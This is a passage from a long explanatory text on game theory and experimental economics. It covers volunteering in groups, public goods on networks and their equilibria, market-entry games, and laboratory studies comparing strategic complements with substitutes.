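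Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make noisy choices: they take the better action more often than the worse, but not always, and more reliably when the difference is large. A later re-analysis of their data, in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, produced almost the same estimates. The rates that it fitted are below, along with the chances of no volunteer that they imply:

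| Group size | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering rate in equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Volunteering rate, fitted with noise | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Chance of no volunteer in equilibrium | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Chance of no volunteer, fitted with noise | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Noise moves everyone's chance of volunteering towards 50%, so people volunteer too little in pairs and too much in groups of twelve. If each of the twelve is eight percentage points more likely to volunteer, the chance of failure falls by two-thirds. Noise can't fully explain the behaviour, though, because individuals differed from one another by more than this model allows.

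In *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), Anita Kopányi-Peuker tested the game in much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia make a single decision each, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of three, almost exactly the predicted rate, and 21 per cent volunteered in the group of about 100, where theory predicts less than 1 per cent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67 per cent of the groups of three had one at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher.

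The large groups achieved this with duplicated effort. In the group of 103, about 22 people gave up 5 euros for a job that needed one of them. At the lower cost, groups of 15 still earned 93 per cent of what they would have earned with a single volunteer, while groups of three earned only 61 per cent. Kopányi-Peuker had just one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence for the largest sizes is limited, but it is consistent with the results for groups of 15.

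When people can wait, they often hold out for someone else to contribute. In an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. Someone invested in about 84 per cent of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, only in the last moments.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo used the timing of offers to identify people who want to be the volunteer. In each group, everyone but one unlucky member received $10. If any of the others gave up $1 or $4, depending on the session, the unlucky member would receive as much as the volunteer had left. People could offer at the first possible moment, at the last, in between or not at all, and only the first to offer paid. Someone who cares only that the unlucky member gets help should wait until the last moment. Offering immediately makes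 sense only for someone whose warm glow from being the one to help is larger than the cost.

Between 15 and 36 per cent of people offered to help at once. The share was lowest when helping was expensive and anonymous, and highest when it was cheap and the experimenters named the donor afterwards. These people did not hold back because of what others might do. Even at 15 per cent, a group of ten would include at least one of them about 80 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred almost always would. One such person is enough to deal with a broken traffic signal. But Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo point out that this does not solve the free-rider problem when a good needs widespread participation. Providing a total of 9.2 units of street lighting is closer to that case.

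### Who pays on a network

A contribution often benefits only some people, as when a household clears the snow from its own stretch of pavement. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied people who benefit from their own contributions and those of the people they are linked to. They found that every network has an equilibrium with specialists, in which some people contribute and the rest free ride, and that many networks have no other kind.

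In such an equilibrium, no two contributors are neighbours, because one of them would then stop giving. Every free rider has at least one contributor as a neighbour. A star network, in which nine people are each linked only to one person at the hub, has two such equilibria. With the street lighting costs and values, either the hub gives 2 units and the nine give nothing, or the nine give 2 units each and the hub gives nothing. Each of the nine enjoys 2 units of lighting in both cases, but the total cost is 16 in the first and 144 in the second.

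The arrangement in which only the hub gives has the lower total contribution, but it is fragile. If the hub gives 1.99 instead of 2 by mistake, each of the nine makes up the missing 0.01. The hub then receives 0.09 from them and cuts its gift to 1.91, so each of the nine raises theirs to 0.09. Within a few more rounds, the nine are giving everything and the hub nothing. The arrangement in which the nine each give 2 has a higher total but recovers easily from such mistakes. If one of the nine slips, the hub still receives far more than it wants and continues to give nothing, so the one who slipped goes back to 2.

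Adding a link can lower the group's payoff. Suppose the ten people form two separate stars, each with a hub and four others, and both hubs pay. The group payoff is 148. If the two hubs are then linked, each would rather rely on the other. One of them stops paying, its four neighbours must each buy their own 2 units, and the best remaining equilibrium yields 132. Bramoullé and Kranton found that, in general, a new link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to supply it, so welfare can be higher with some links missing.

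Free riding can also look more common than it is. Jackson (2017), in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*, observes that well-connected people are over-represented among everyone's acquaintances. When contributions are substitutes, well-connected people also free ride the most, because they have the most contributions from others to rely on. In the ten-person star network where everyone except the center contributes, the center is the only other person each contributor can observe.

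### How many equilibria a network allows

A neighbour's contribution need not be a perfect replacement for one's own. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, let a unit from a neighbour be worth a fraction δ of one's own unit, with δ between 0 and 1. If people want a total of 1, a person's best response is

x = max(0, 1 − δ × the sum of the neighbours' contributions).

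If I give more, my neighbour gives less, and my neighbour's other neighbours give more. The effect alternates in this way as it spreads through the network, and whether it dies out or grows depends on the network's lowest eigenvalue.

Each eigenvalue goes with a pattern of changes in which the changes among any person's neighbours add up to the eigenvalue times that person's own change. The lowest eigenvalue, λ, is negative, so in its pattern people tend to move in the opposite direction from their neighbours. If a person gives one unit more, the neighbours give |λ| less in total, which is equivalent to a loss of δ|λ| units of the person's own giving. If δ|λ| is above 1, this loss exceeds the extra unit, so the person's best response is to give still more, while the neighbours give still less. If it is below 1, the changes fade. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that there is a unique equilibrium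 whenever δ is below 1/|λ|. Above that limit, there is always an equilibrium in which somebody gives nothing.

Three ways of linking ten people show how much the shape matters:

| Links among ten people | Lowest eigenvalue | Unique equilibrium guaranteed if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | −1 | 1 |
| One hub, nine around it | −3 | 1/3 |
| Two sides of five, each person to the whole other side | −5 | 1/5 |

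The last network divides most easily because it consists of two groups with no links inside either. When one group gives less, the other gives more, which lets the first cut back again. Above δ = 1/5, either group can end up providing the good for both. When everyone is linked to everyone else, no such groups exist, and the equilibrium stops being unique only at δ = 1. This is the case in the street-lighting example, where contributors can divide the 2 units in infinitely many ways.

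For complements, the corresponding guarantee of a single equilibrium depends on the highest eigenvalue, as Bramoullé and Kranton explain in *Games Played on Networks* (2015). When ten people are all linked to one another, that eigenvalue is 9, so the guarantee applies only when δ is below 1/9 in size. On this network, substitutes can therefore be much stronger than complements before a second equilibrium becomes possible.

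The star can have a single equilibrium even where the guarantee does not apply. If everyone wants the same total, it has one for every δ below 1, and above δ = 1/9 the hub gives nothing and the nine others give everything. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, found the exact condition for uniqueness to hold whatever the participants' costs and tastes. When links work equally in both directions, this condition reduces to the eigenvalue limit. A star with δ between 1/3 and 1 therefore has one equilibrium if its members are identical but can have several if they differ.

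### When best responses settle

When the ten neighbours take turns, they reach 2 units because each change that improves a neighbour's own payoff also raises the quantity P = 2G − G²/2. If one neighbour changes their gift while the others keep theirs fixed, that neighbour's payoff changes by exactly as much as P does. Each best response therefore raises P or leaves it unchanged. Since P cannot exceed 2, its value at G = 2, the neighbours cannot keep cycling through the same gifts. When all ten move at once, each expects to raise P, but together they overshoot and lower it from 0 to −160.

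A game with such a function is a potential game. The function need not measure anyone's welfare. Here, P peaks at 2 units, while the group's total payoff peaks at 9.2. Bramoullé and colleagues use a potential function for public goods on networks, which requires links to work equally in both directions. Pradeep Dubey, Ori Haimanko and Andriy Zapechelnyuk extended the approach in 2006 to a wide class of games in which players respond to an aggregate of the others' actions, whether as substitutes or as complements. They used a weaker kind of potential, which must reflect players' best responses but need not match the changes in their payoffs.

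Even when a group is certain to settle, it can take a long time. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, let one randomly chosen person respond at a time and count a round as one move per person on average. Close to a stable equilibrium, the remaining distance from it shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−(1 + δλ)T) after T rounds, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network that links the active contributors. For ten people all linked to one another, λ is −1, and reducing the distance to a hundredth of its size takes about 46 rounds at δ = 0.9 and about 460 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1 there is no such delay, because any division of the total is an equilibrium.

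Eigenvalues alone do not determine whether a network slows down. Misiak and Dziubiński compared two five-person networks with identical eigenvalues, a star and a ring of four plus one unconnected person. Near δ = 1/2, only the ring slowed down badly.

Much of the delay comes from people who start to contribute late. In a row of five people, with δ = 0.99 and each person wanting a total of 1, the two people at each end may at first come to share the work, while the middle person relies on the neighbours. As the pairs settle, each member's contribution approaches about 0.503. The middle person then receives 0.995 from the two neighbours, just short of 1, and begins to give a little. The neighbours cut back, the middle person gives more, and eventually the first, third and fifth people make all the contributions. In 10,000 simulated runs with five people in a row, about 21 per cent were slow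 to converge. In larger networks, one such shift can set off another, and Misiak and Dziubiński show that the chain can be arbitrarily long.

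## Is the trouble with public goods the offsetting of actions or the incentive to free-ride?

The ten neighbours buying street lighting stop at 2 units, although 9.2 would be best for the group. Either free riding or crowding out could explain the shortfall. Comparing the neighbours with ten firms that adopt a common standard cannot show which is responsible, because the firms differ from them in both respects. The firms' actions reinforce one another, and no firm wants to leave the efficient outcome.

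### Free riding with nothing to offset

Economists most often study public goods in the laboratory with a game in which contributions do not interact at all. In the version used by Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, four people have 20 tokens each. A token kept pays its owner £1, and a token put into a common project pays 40p to each of the four. If player i contributes gᵢ tokens and the group contributes G, the player earns

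uᵢ = (20 − gᵢ) + 0.4G.

Contributing one more token costs the player a net 60p, whether the other three have given nothing or everything. The cross-partial derivative is therefore zero, so contributions are neither complements nor substitutes. Yet the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium. If everyone contributes everything, each earns £32, but a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute earns £44. If everyone reasons this way, each ends up with £20, so the incentive to free-ride causes the failure without any substitutability.

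The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem with two players and two actions. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse, but refusing leaves a player 2 better off whatever the other does. In some prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from refusing depends a little on the other player's action. If mutual cooperation gave each player 2 instead of 1, a player would gain only 1 by refusing when the other cooperated, but still 2 when the other refused. The actions would then be strategic complements, and both players would still refuse.

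Some people respond to others' contributions even when they have no monetary reason to. Fallucchi and colleagues asked 148 participants what they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About 32 per cent gave little or nothing whatever the average, but 27 per cent roughly matched it, and another 22 per cent followed it about halfway.

The same participants also played three games in which a player looking only to personal earnings would give something. All three had a symmetric equilibrium at 7 tokens, but the most profitable response to others' gifts was flat in one, rising in another and falling in the third. When people had to choose without knowing what others gave, average contributions were:

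| Game | Equilibrium | Average contribution | Excess over equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no interaction | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Interior, no interaction | 7 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| Complements | 7 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Substitutes | 7 | 11.1 | 4.1 |

Raising the private incentive from 0 to 7 tokens increased contributions by about 6, while switching between complements and substitutes changed them by 1.4, in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The second comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of switching, because the payoff formulas also change the spillover. For someone giving 7 tokens, another person's token is worth about 49p in the game of substitutes and 31p in the game of complements. People also played each game only once, without feedback, so the results can't show where contributions would settle after repeated play.

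### Four combinations

Spillovers can be positive or negative, and so can the effect on other people's incentives. That gives four kinds of situation:

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive spillover** | Joining a messaging system | Paying for a public good with diminishing returns |
| **Negative spillover** | Building weapons in an arms race | Fishing a shared stock, or driving on a crowded road |

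One party's action can help or hurt others, and it can make them want to do more or less of the same. A country's new weapons make its rival less safe and more eager to arm, while a boat's catch leaves fewer fish for other boats, which hurts them and gives them less reason to go out. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*, classify arms races and common resources this way, and cite Eaton (2004), *The elementary economics of social dilemmas*, for a typology based on these two distinctions. Eaton describes a social dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous range of actions. In such dilemmas, everyone would be better off if all did more than in equilibrium when spillovers are positive, or less when they are negative, as Potters and Suetens note, citing a 2002 chapter by Eaton and Mukesh Eswaran.

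Whether a spillover is positive depends on what counts as "more". If we record the days that each boat spends in port instead of at sea, the same game has a positive spillover, since a day in port leaves fish for the others. The interaction keeps its sign, because reversing the scale for both players multiplies the cross-partial by −1 twice but the spillover only once. Measured in days in port, a fishing ground is therefore much like a public good. Staying in port benefits everybody, and the others respond to one boat's restraint by fishing more.

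Potters and Suetens used this reversal to test whether the sign of the spillover matters in itself. They had 55 pairs of students each play one of four games for 30 paid rounds, and measured cooperation on a scale from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the choices that maximise the pair's total payoff. With substitutes, average cooperation was 0.17 when the spillover was positive and 0.24 when it was negative. With complements, it was 0.42 and 0.49. Neither difference between positive and negative spillovers was statistically significant. The next section covers the larger gap between complements and substitutes, along with other laboratory evidence.

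### One formula for both

A two-person example allows the spillover and the interaction to vary separately. Let player i choose an effort xᵢ, let the other player choose xⱼ, and let player i's payoff be

uᵢ = xᵢ + b·xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ²/2 + k·xⱼ.

The cross-partial is b, so the efforts are complements if b is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The last term is the benefit (or harm, if k is negative) that player i receives from the other player's effort, whatever player i does.

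Player i's gain from slightly more effort is 1 + b·xⱼ − xᵢ. Setting this to zero gives the best response, xᵢ = 1 + b·xⱼ, and when both players respond in this way each chooses

x = 1/(1 − b).

To find the efficient outcome, suppose that both choose the same x. Each then receives (1 + k)x − (1/2 − b)x², which is highest at

x = (1 + k)/(1 − 2b).

The number k appears in the second formula but not in the first. It can move the efficient outcome anywhere without moving the players at all:

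| b | k | Equilibrium effort | Efficient effort | Kind of situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 | Complements, positive spillover |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 | Substitutes, positive spillover |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No interaction, positive spillover |
| −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Substitutes, no spillover at equilibrium |
| 0.25 | −1 | 1.33 | 0 | Complements, negative spillover |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Substitutes, negative spillover |

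Players also supply too little effort when their efforts are complements. In the first row they supply two-thirds of the efficient effort, only slightly more than the three-fifths in the second. In the fourth row their efforts still offset each other, but the equilibrium is efficient, because at an effort of 0.8 a little more effort by one player neither helps nor harms the other. The gap between equilibrium and efficient effort comes from the spillover, b·xᵢ + k. The spillover can't be removed entirely while there is any interaction, because b is part of it, so each player's payoff must depend on the other's effort at most levels of their own.

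The sign of b matters when one player tries to lead. Suppose that player A can commit to an effort before B chooses. For every unit that A adds, B adds a quarter of a unit in the first row and withdraws a quarter in the second. The responses also change what A would want to commit to:

- With b = 0.25 and k = 0, A does best by committing to 1.43, a little above the equilibrium. B follows up to 1.36. Both gain, A slightly (from 0.889 to 0.893) and B rather more (to 0.921).
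- With b = −0.25 and k = 1, A does best by committing to only 0.57. B makes up part of the shortfall by going to 0.86. A's payoff rises from 1.12 to 1.14, but B's falls to 0.94, and the pair loses overall.

The power to commit helps the pair when efforts are complements and harms it when they are substitutes. Potters and Suetens state more generally that if the other player responds selfishly, a player who moves away from equilibrium in the cooperative direction ends up better off with complements and worse off with substitutes. They also cite two theoretical papers from the 1990s that conclude that altruism can pay in money terms in games of complements but not in games of substitutes.

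The reward for leading is limited, though. If A raised its effort to the efficient level of 2 in the first row, B would raise its own only to 1.5, and A's payoff would be 0.75, less than in equilibrium. Complementarity leads each player to match part of the other's increase in effort, but the pair still needs some other reason to reach the efficient level.

Groups provide too little of an ordinary public good because their members free-ride. Contributions are also strategic substitutes, so when one member gives more, the others give less and offset part of the increase. Without this substitutability, members would still free-ride, as they do in the linear game.

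### Arms races

Reinforcement alone does not produce good coordination, as an arms race shows. In the fifth row of the table, where k is −1, each player's effort harms the other. Two countries that start with no weapons and respond to each other's last choice move to 1, then 1.25, then 1.31, and approach 1.33 without overshooting. At 1.33, each has a payoff of −0.44, whereas both would have 0 if neither had armed.

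The countries have coordinated smoothly on a bad outcome. Cooper and John show that negative spillovers reverse the usual ranking of equilibria. If there are several symmetric equilibria, everyone prefers the one with the least activity, and even that one has more activity than is good for them. A group whose members expect high activity from one another can be stuck at the high equilibrium as firmly as an industry can be stuck with nobody adopting.

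The same reinforcement would also help the countries disarm. If one country can credibly commit to 1.14 instead of 1.33, the other comes down to 1.29, and both are better off. But the first country's payoff rises only from −0.44 to −0.43, and it falls to −0.46 if the rival doesn't respond, so a government might understandably not take the chance.

### Entering a crowded market

Market-entry games pose the opposite difficulty for the claim, since the players' choices offset one another, yet groups do remarkably well by one measure. Each of N people decides privately whether to enter a market. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) gives the usual payoffs. A player who stays out earns v, and one who enters earns v + r(c − m), where m is the number of entrants and c is the market's capacity. Entering therefore earns more than staying out only when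 m is below c.

In an invented example with 20 people, v = 10, r = 2 and c = 8.5, each entrant gets 11 if eight enter, but a ninth would get 9. Every equilibrium in which nobody randomises therefore has exactly eight entrants, who can be chosen in 125,970 ways. In another equilibrium, everyone enters with probability 0.39, and an average of 7.9 people enter.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reported on such games in 1988, found that the number of entrants came so close to the prediction that it looked to him like magic, since the games had many equilibria and the players could not talk to each other. Other researchers have adopted the word, and *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of how people reason in games, has a section headed "Kahneman's Entry Magic".

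Later experiments found the same thing. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (1995), Sundali, Seale and Rapoport had groups of 20 decide repeatedly whether to enter a market of known capacity. Total entry quickly converged to equilibrium. The larger-group experiments in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, by Rapoport and others, varied the capacity at random and gave players who stayed out a gain in some cases and a loss in others. Individuals behaved very differently from one another, and practice did not reduce the differences. In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), Erev and Rapoport ran a 12-player version and found that play converged quickly even when players had little information.

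Substitutability helps here because people can correct the total number of entrants without first settling who enters. If too many enter, returns are poor and some leave, while if too few enter, good returns attract others. The number would swing wildly if everyone responded fully and at once, but people differ and do not all switch together.

Groups take longer to settle who enters the market and who stays out. In earlier experiments, no group's individual choices matched an equilibrium, even when the total number of entrants did. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two standard models of learning eventually lead to sorting, in which some people always enter and the others never do. They then ran an unchanging game for 100 rounds to give sorting time to appear. Groups whose members saw only their own payoffs began to approach it near the end. Knowing the payoff rule and the total number of entrants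 made little difference. Groups that also saw what each individual had done sorted themselves much sooner, although neither learning model gives this information any role. Perhaps a person who sees the same rivals enter round after round comes to expect them to continue, and so stays out.

The equilibrium that the group matches as if by magic is a poor outcome for the group. Each entrant lowers the payoff of every other entrant by r. In the example, eight entrants together earn 8 more than they would by staying out, but four entrants would together earn 36 more. A group that settles on eight forgoes over three-quarters of the possible gain, much as a fishing fleet does when boats keep joining until the catch barely repays the trip.

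### Which tests depend on what

A benefit like k·xⱼ adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever that player chooses. It therefore can't change the best responses or equilibria of self-interested players, or the path they take if each reacts only to the others' choices. We can use this to sort the five tests of how readily players coordinate.

The first test is whether the efficient outcome is an equilibrium, which depends on spillovers. The ten firms pass this test despite their spillovers, because the private gain from adopting is enough to keep every firm in.

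The second and fourth tests, whether players reach any equilibrium and how fast, depend on the interaction. In the two-person example, players who start from zero go 1, 1.25, 1.31 with complements and 1, 0.75, 0.81 with substitutes. They approach equilibrium from one side with complements and zigzag around it with substitutes, but in both cases the remaining distance falls by three quarters each round. The pace depends more on the size of b than on its sign.

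The third test, reaching the better equilibrium, depends on both interaction and spillovers. Interaction determines how many equilibria there are and which one the players move towards, and spillovers determine which one is better. Suppose each household on the river's messaging system also causes a nuisance worth 0.5 to every other household, whether or not the other household has joined. This changes neither the gain from joining at any given number of users nor the tipping point. But with all ten on the system, each household now gets −2 instead of 2.5, so the better equilibrium is the one with nobody on it.

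The fifth test, whether an outcome survives mistakes, also depends on the gains from acting and therefore on the interaction. The nuisance does not change how many accidental departures the messaging system can withstand or the long-run tendency towards nobody using it. However, nobody using the system is now the best outcome for the households.

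## Do people coordinate better in the laboratory when their actions reinforce each other?

In laboratory markets, sellers who set prices tend to keep them above the equilibrium level, which benefits them as a group, while sellers who choose quantities tend to produce more than in equilibrium, which reduces their profits. Charles Holt drew attention to this contrast in a 1995 survey and asked what caused it. Prices are usually strategic complements and quantities strategic substitutes, so that difference could be the cause.

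Other explanations are possible, though. Sellers in these experiments usually have more to gain from colluding on prices than on quantities, and people may behave differently just because a number is called a "price". The equilibrium also tends to be near the bottom of the permitted range, so sellers who picked numbers at random would average above it. That would look like cooperation if the numbers were prices and like fierce competition if they were quantities.

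### Two matched games

Potters and Suetens designed their games to remove these differences. Players chose numbers from 0 to 28, with no mention of prices or quantities. They kept the same partner for all 30 rounds, knew how many rounds there would be, and saw each other's choice after every round. In the versions with a positive spillover, a player who chooses x while the partner chooses y gets

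- complements: −28 + 5.474x + 0.01y − 0.278x² + 0.0055y² + 0.165xy
- substitutes: −28 + 2.969x + 2.515y − 0.082x² + 0.023y² − 0.0485xy

These coefficients make the two games agree on most of what might affect cooperation:

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium choice | 14 | 14 |
| Choice that maximises the pair's total (full cooperation) | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Payoff to each in equilibrium | 27.71 | 27.71 |
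| Payoff to each with full cooperation | 41.94 | 41.94 |
| Payoff from the best response to a partner's 25.5 | 60.14 | 60.14 |
| Slope of the best response | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Best response to a partner's 25.5 | 17.4 | 10.6 |

Both games fail the first test, because full cooperation is efficient but is not an equilibrium of a single round. In each game, either player could raise their payoff from 41.94 to 60.14 by cutting back alone.

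With the positive-spillover and negative-spillover versions combined, average cooperation on the scale from 0 to 1 was:

| Rounds | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1–15 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 16–30 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Last | 0.12 | −0.26 |

The difference is statistically significant over all 30 rounds (p = 0.012, one-sided) but not in the first round. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how partners responded to each other rather than from how willing they were to cooperate at the start.

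In each game, 11 pairs reached full cooperation and kept it up until the last few rounds. They took an average of 7 rounds to get there with complements and 14 with substitutes. The remaining pairs account for about two-thirds of the overall gap between the two games' averages. The 17 with complements averaged 0.20, which is above the equilibrium, and the 16 with substitutes averaged −0.08. Complementarity helped pairs reach full cooperation sooner but did not make it more common.

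### When a cooperator meets a best-responder

Potters and Suetens explain the gap with an idea from John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman, who in 1991 studied populations in which some people cooperate and others give their best response. Haltiwanger and Waldman found that, for the same mix of people, the average outcome moves further from equilibrium, towards cooperation, when actions are complements.

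If one player always chooses 25.5, a partner who gives the best response chooses 17.4 with complements and 10.6 with substitutes. The pair averages about 21.5 with complements, which is 0.65 on the cooperation scale, and about 18 with substitutes, which is 0.35. The partner is equally selfish in both games and earns 60.14 in both. The scores differ because the selfish response to a cooperative choice is to raise one's own choice part of the way toward it with complements, but to lower it with substitutes.

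According to this account, two cooperators reach full cooperation in either game, so the difference between the games comes from pairs with one cooperative and one uncooperative player. The data fit this reasonably well. Partners' choices differed by 4.4 on average with substitutes but only 1.6 with complements, and most of the gap in cooperation came from pairs that never cooperated fully. Potters and Suetens also simulated a population of cooperative and uncooperative players and reproduced the main patterns.

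This account doesn't explain why the unsuccessful pairs with substitutes averaged below the equilibrium, since a cooperator and a best-responder would average above it in both games. The simulations therefore include some spite, meaning that a player tries to maximise their own payoff minus their partner's. With these payoffs, a spiteful player chooses 9.6 with complements and 2.2 with substitutes, whatever the partner does, so spite lowers the average much further with substitutes.

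People also reciprocated more than they would have if they had always chosen their best response. When one player's choice rose by 1, the partner's next choice rose by about 0.31 on average with complements and 0.14 with substitutes, even though the best response with substitutes was to cut it by 0.3. This reciprocity can make substitutes behave a little like complements in practice, although the payoffs strengthen it with complements and weaken it with substitutes.

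A pair of players can have a higher average choice and still earn less. When one player makes the fully cooperative choice of 25.5 and the other gives the best response, the average choice is higher with complements, but the two together earn 66.0, compared with 70.9 with substitutes. If the first player chooses 17 instead, the pair earns more with complements, about 63 compared with 60. Potters and Suetens report that their conclusions hold when they measure cooperation by earnings instead of choices, but a full cooperator paired with a best-responder would not produce that result.

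If strategic complements help people cooperate because each player gains by following the other, a stronger incentive to follow should help more. Potters and Suetens (2020) tested this in *Optimization Incentives in Dilemma Games with Strategic Complementarity*. Each of 37 pairs in Copenhagen played one of three games with strategic complements for 30 rounds. In all three games, the equilibrium choice was 2 and full cooperation was 8. With a best-response slope of 0.2, a player's best response to a partner's choice of 8 is 3.2, and with a slope of 0.6 it is 5.6. Raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.6, while keeping the reward for defecting the same, increased both average choices and the rate of full cooperation.

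With the steeper slope, players also lost more by departing from their best response. The third game increased this loss while keeping the slope at 0.2, and cooperation did not increase. This suggests that the slope mattered more than the size of the loss, although the third game also made defection more tempting by raising its payoff from 140.4 to 209.5. Each game had only 10 to 14 pairs.

### The same games with no known end

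In *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016) had 160 students in Tilburg each play one of the two original games for at least 20 matches. After each round there was a 90 per cent chance of another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner.

Full cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game because players don't know when a match will end. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects and then choose 14 for the rest of the match. Cooperating throughout earns 41.94 a round for an expected ten rounds, or about 419. Defecting at once earns 60.14 in the first round and then 27.71 a round for an expected nine rounds, or about 310. These payoffs are the same for complements and substitutes, so in both games cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another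 round is above about 56 per cent. Choosing 14 in every round is also an equilibrium, so this experiment addresses the third test, whether players reach the better equilibrium.

On average, neither game did better. The mean choice was 18.7 with complements and 19.1 with substitutes, a difference well within the range of chance. But the averages hid two opposite effects:

| All rounds of the first 20 matches | Complements | Substitutes |
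|---|---|---|
| Share of choices at full cooperation (25 to 26) | 14% | 27% |
| Average of all other choices | 17.6 | 16.6 |

Full cooperation was more common with substitutes than with complements, and the gap remained as students gained experience. In the last ten matches, the rates were 36 per cent with substitutes and 20 per cent with complements according to the working paper's table, but about 40 and 25 per cent according to its text. Students who were not cooperating fully chose higher numbers with complements, as the story of the cooperator and the best-responder predicts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

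The advantage of substitutes began in the first round with a new partner, when about 18 per cent of students chose full cooperation with substitutes and 5 per cent did with complements. The version published in 2021, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, also reports more cooperative first-round choices with substitutes, but reports that this lead disappeared during a match because players with complements were more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves.

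### The cost of cooperating alone

Mermer and colleagues attribute the first-round difference to the risk of betrayal. If a player chooses 25.5 and the partner gives the best response, the cooperator gets 5.89 with complements and 10.71 with substitutes. They combine this with a condition that Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under this condition, players cooperate only if the chance of another round is above

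(b − c + d − a)/(b − a),

where b is the payoff from betraying a cooperator, c from mutual cooperation, d from mutual defection and a from cooperating with a defector. The first part, b − c, is the temptation to defect, and the second, d − a, is what a cooperator loses if the partner defects.

If players choose only between 25.5 and the best response to it, the threshold for the chance of continuing is 0.87 with complements and 0.52 with substitutes. The actual chance, 0.90, is above both, but only just with complements. Similarly, a player who thinks the partner will either reciprocate or always defect should cooperate only if the chance of a reciprocator is at least 39 per cent with complements, or 4 per cent with substitutes.

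The thresholds differ more because of what two defectors earn than because of what a betrayed cooperator earns. Two defectors get 34.90 each with complements and 18.17 with substitutes. With complements, the best response to a cooperator is 17.4, which is above the equilibrium choice, so two players who both "defect" in this way do fairly well and have less to gain from cooperating. The betrayed cooperator's payoff has very little effect. If it were 10.71 with complements too, the threshold would fall only from 0.87 to 0.86.

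Cooperating alone is riskier with complements. In the first round, a selfish partner may well choose 14, because nothing has yet suggested that the other player will choose 25.5. A player who also chooses 14 gets 27.7 in either game. Choosing 25.5 instead gives −9.1 with complements, which is 36.8 less, and 16.8 with substitutes, which is 10.9 less.

This difference comes from how Potters and Suetens matched the games. To keep the other benchmarks equal, they had to make a player's payoff fall more than three times as steeply with complements as with substitutes when that player alone moves away from the best response (the coefficients on x² are 0.278 and 0.082). Complements need not carry a greater risk in other settings, but the result does show that a strong incentive to follow others is of limited use if nobody is willing to go first.

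The students in the first experiment had the same payoffs, and so ran the same risk, but they played 30 rounds with one partner. This let them raise their choices gradually, and they often took about ten rounds to reach full cooperation. When a game is expected to last only ten rounds, pairs rarely have time for this and depend much more on someone cooperating immediately. Mermer and colleagues therefore suggest that complements do better in long games with a known end, and substitutes in short games with an unknown end. They offer this as a hypothesis because the two experiments differ in several ways.

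### Strategies fixed in advance

Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018), in *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, reversed the ranking within a single experiment. Their 288 students in Maastricht chose among four actions in matches of uncertain length. At the start of each match, each student programmed a first move and a reply to each of the partner's actions. In one version, students could later pay a small fee to change the program. In another, they could only pay a larger fee to override it for a single round.

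The games of complements and substitutes had the same payoffs for mutual cooperation, for equilibrium play, for the best defection against a cooperator, and for the cooperator who suffered it. In the last four of the ten matches, the share of students who opened with full cooperation was:

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Program fixed for the match | 19.6% | 35.2% |
| Program open to change | 43.5% | 36.5% |

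Letting students change their programs more than doubled cooperative openings with complements and made almost no difference with substitutes. A betrayed cooperator got the same payoff in both games, so that payoff can't explain the contrast. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people fear miscoordination, meaning the most they could lose if their partner acted quite differently than they expected. For cooperative programs, this potential loss was larger with complements than with substitutes, and being able to change the program limits it.

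They developed this explanation after standard theories had failed to account for the results, so it needs a separate test. In a regression on the share of the possible gains that pairs achieved, the evidence was also stronger that substitutes did better with fixed programs (p = 0.044) than that complements did better with flexible ones (p = 0.073).

### Five people on a network

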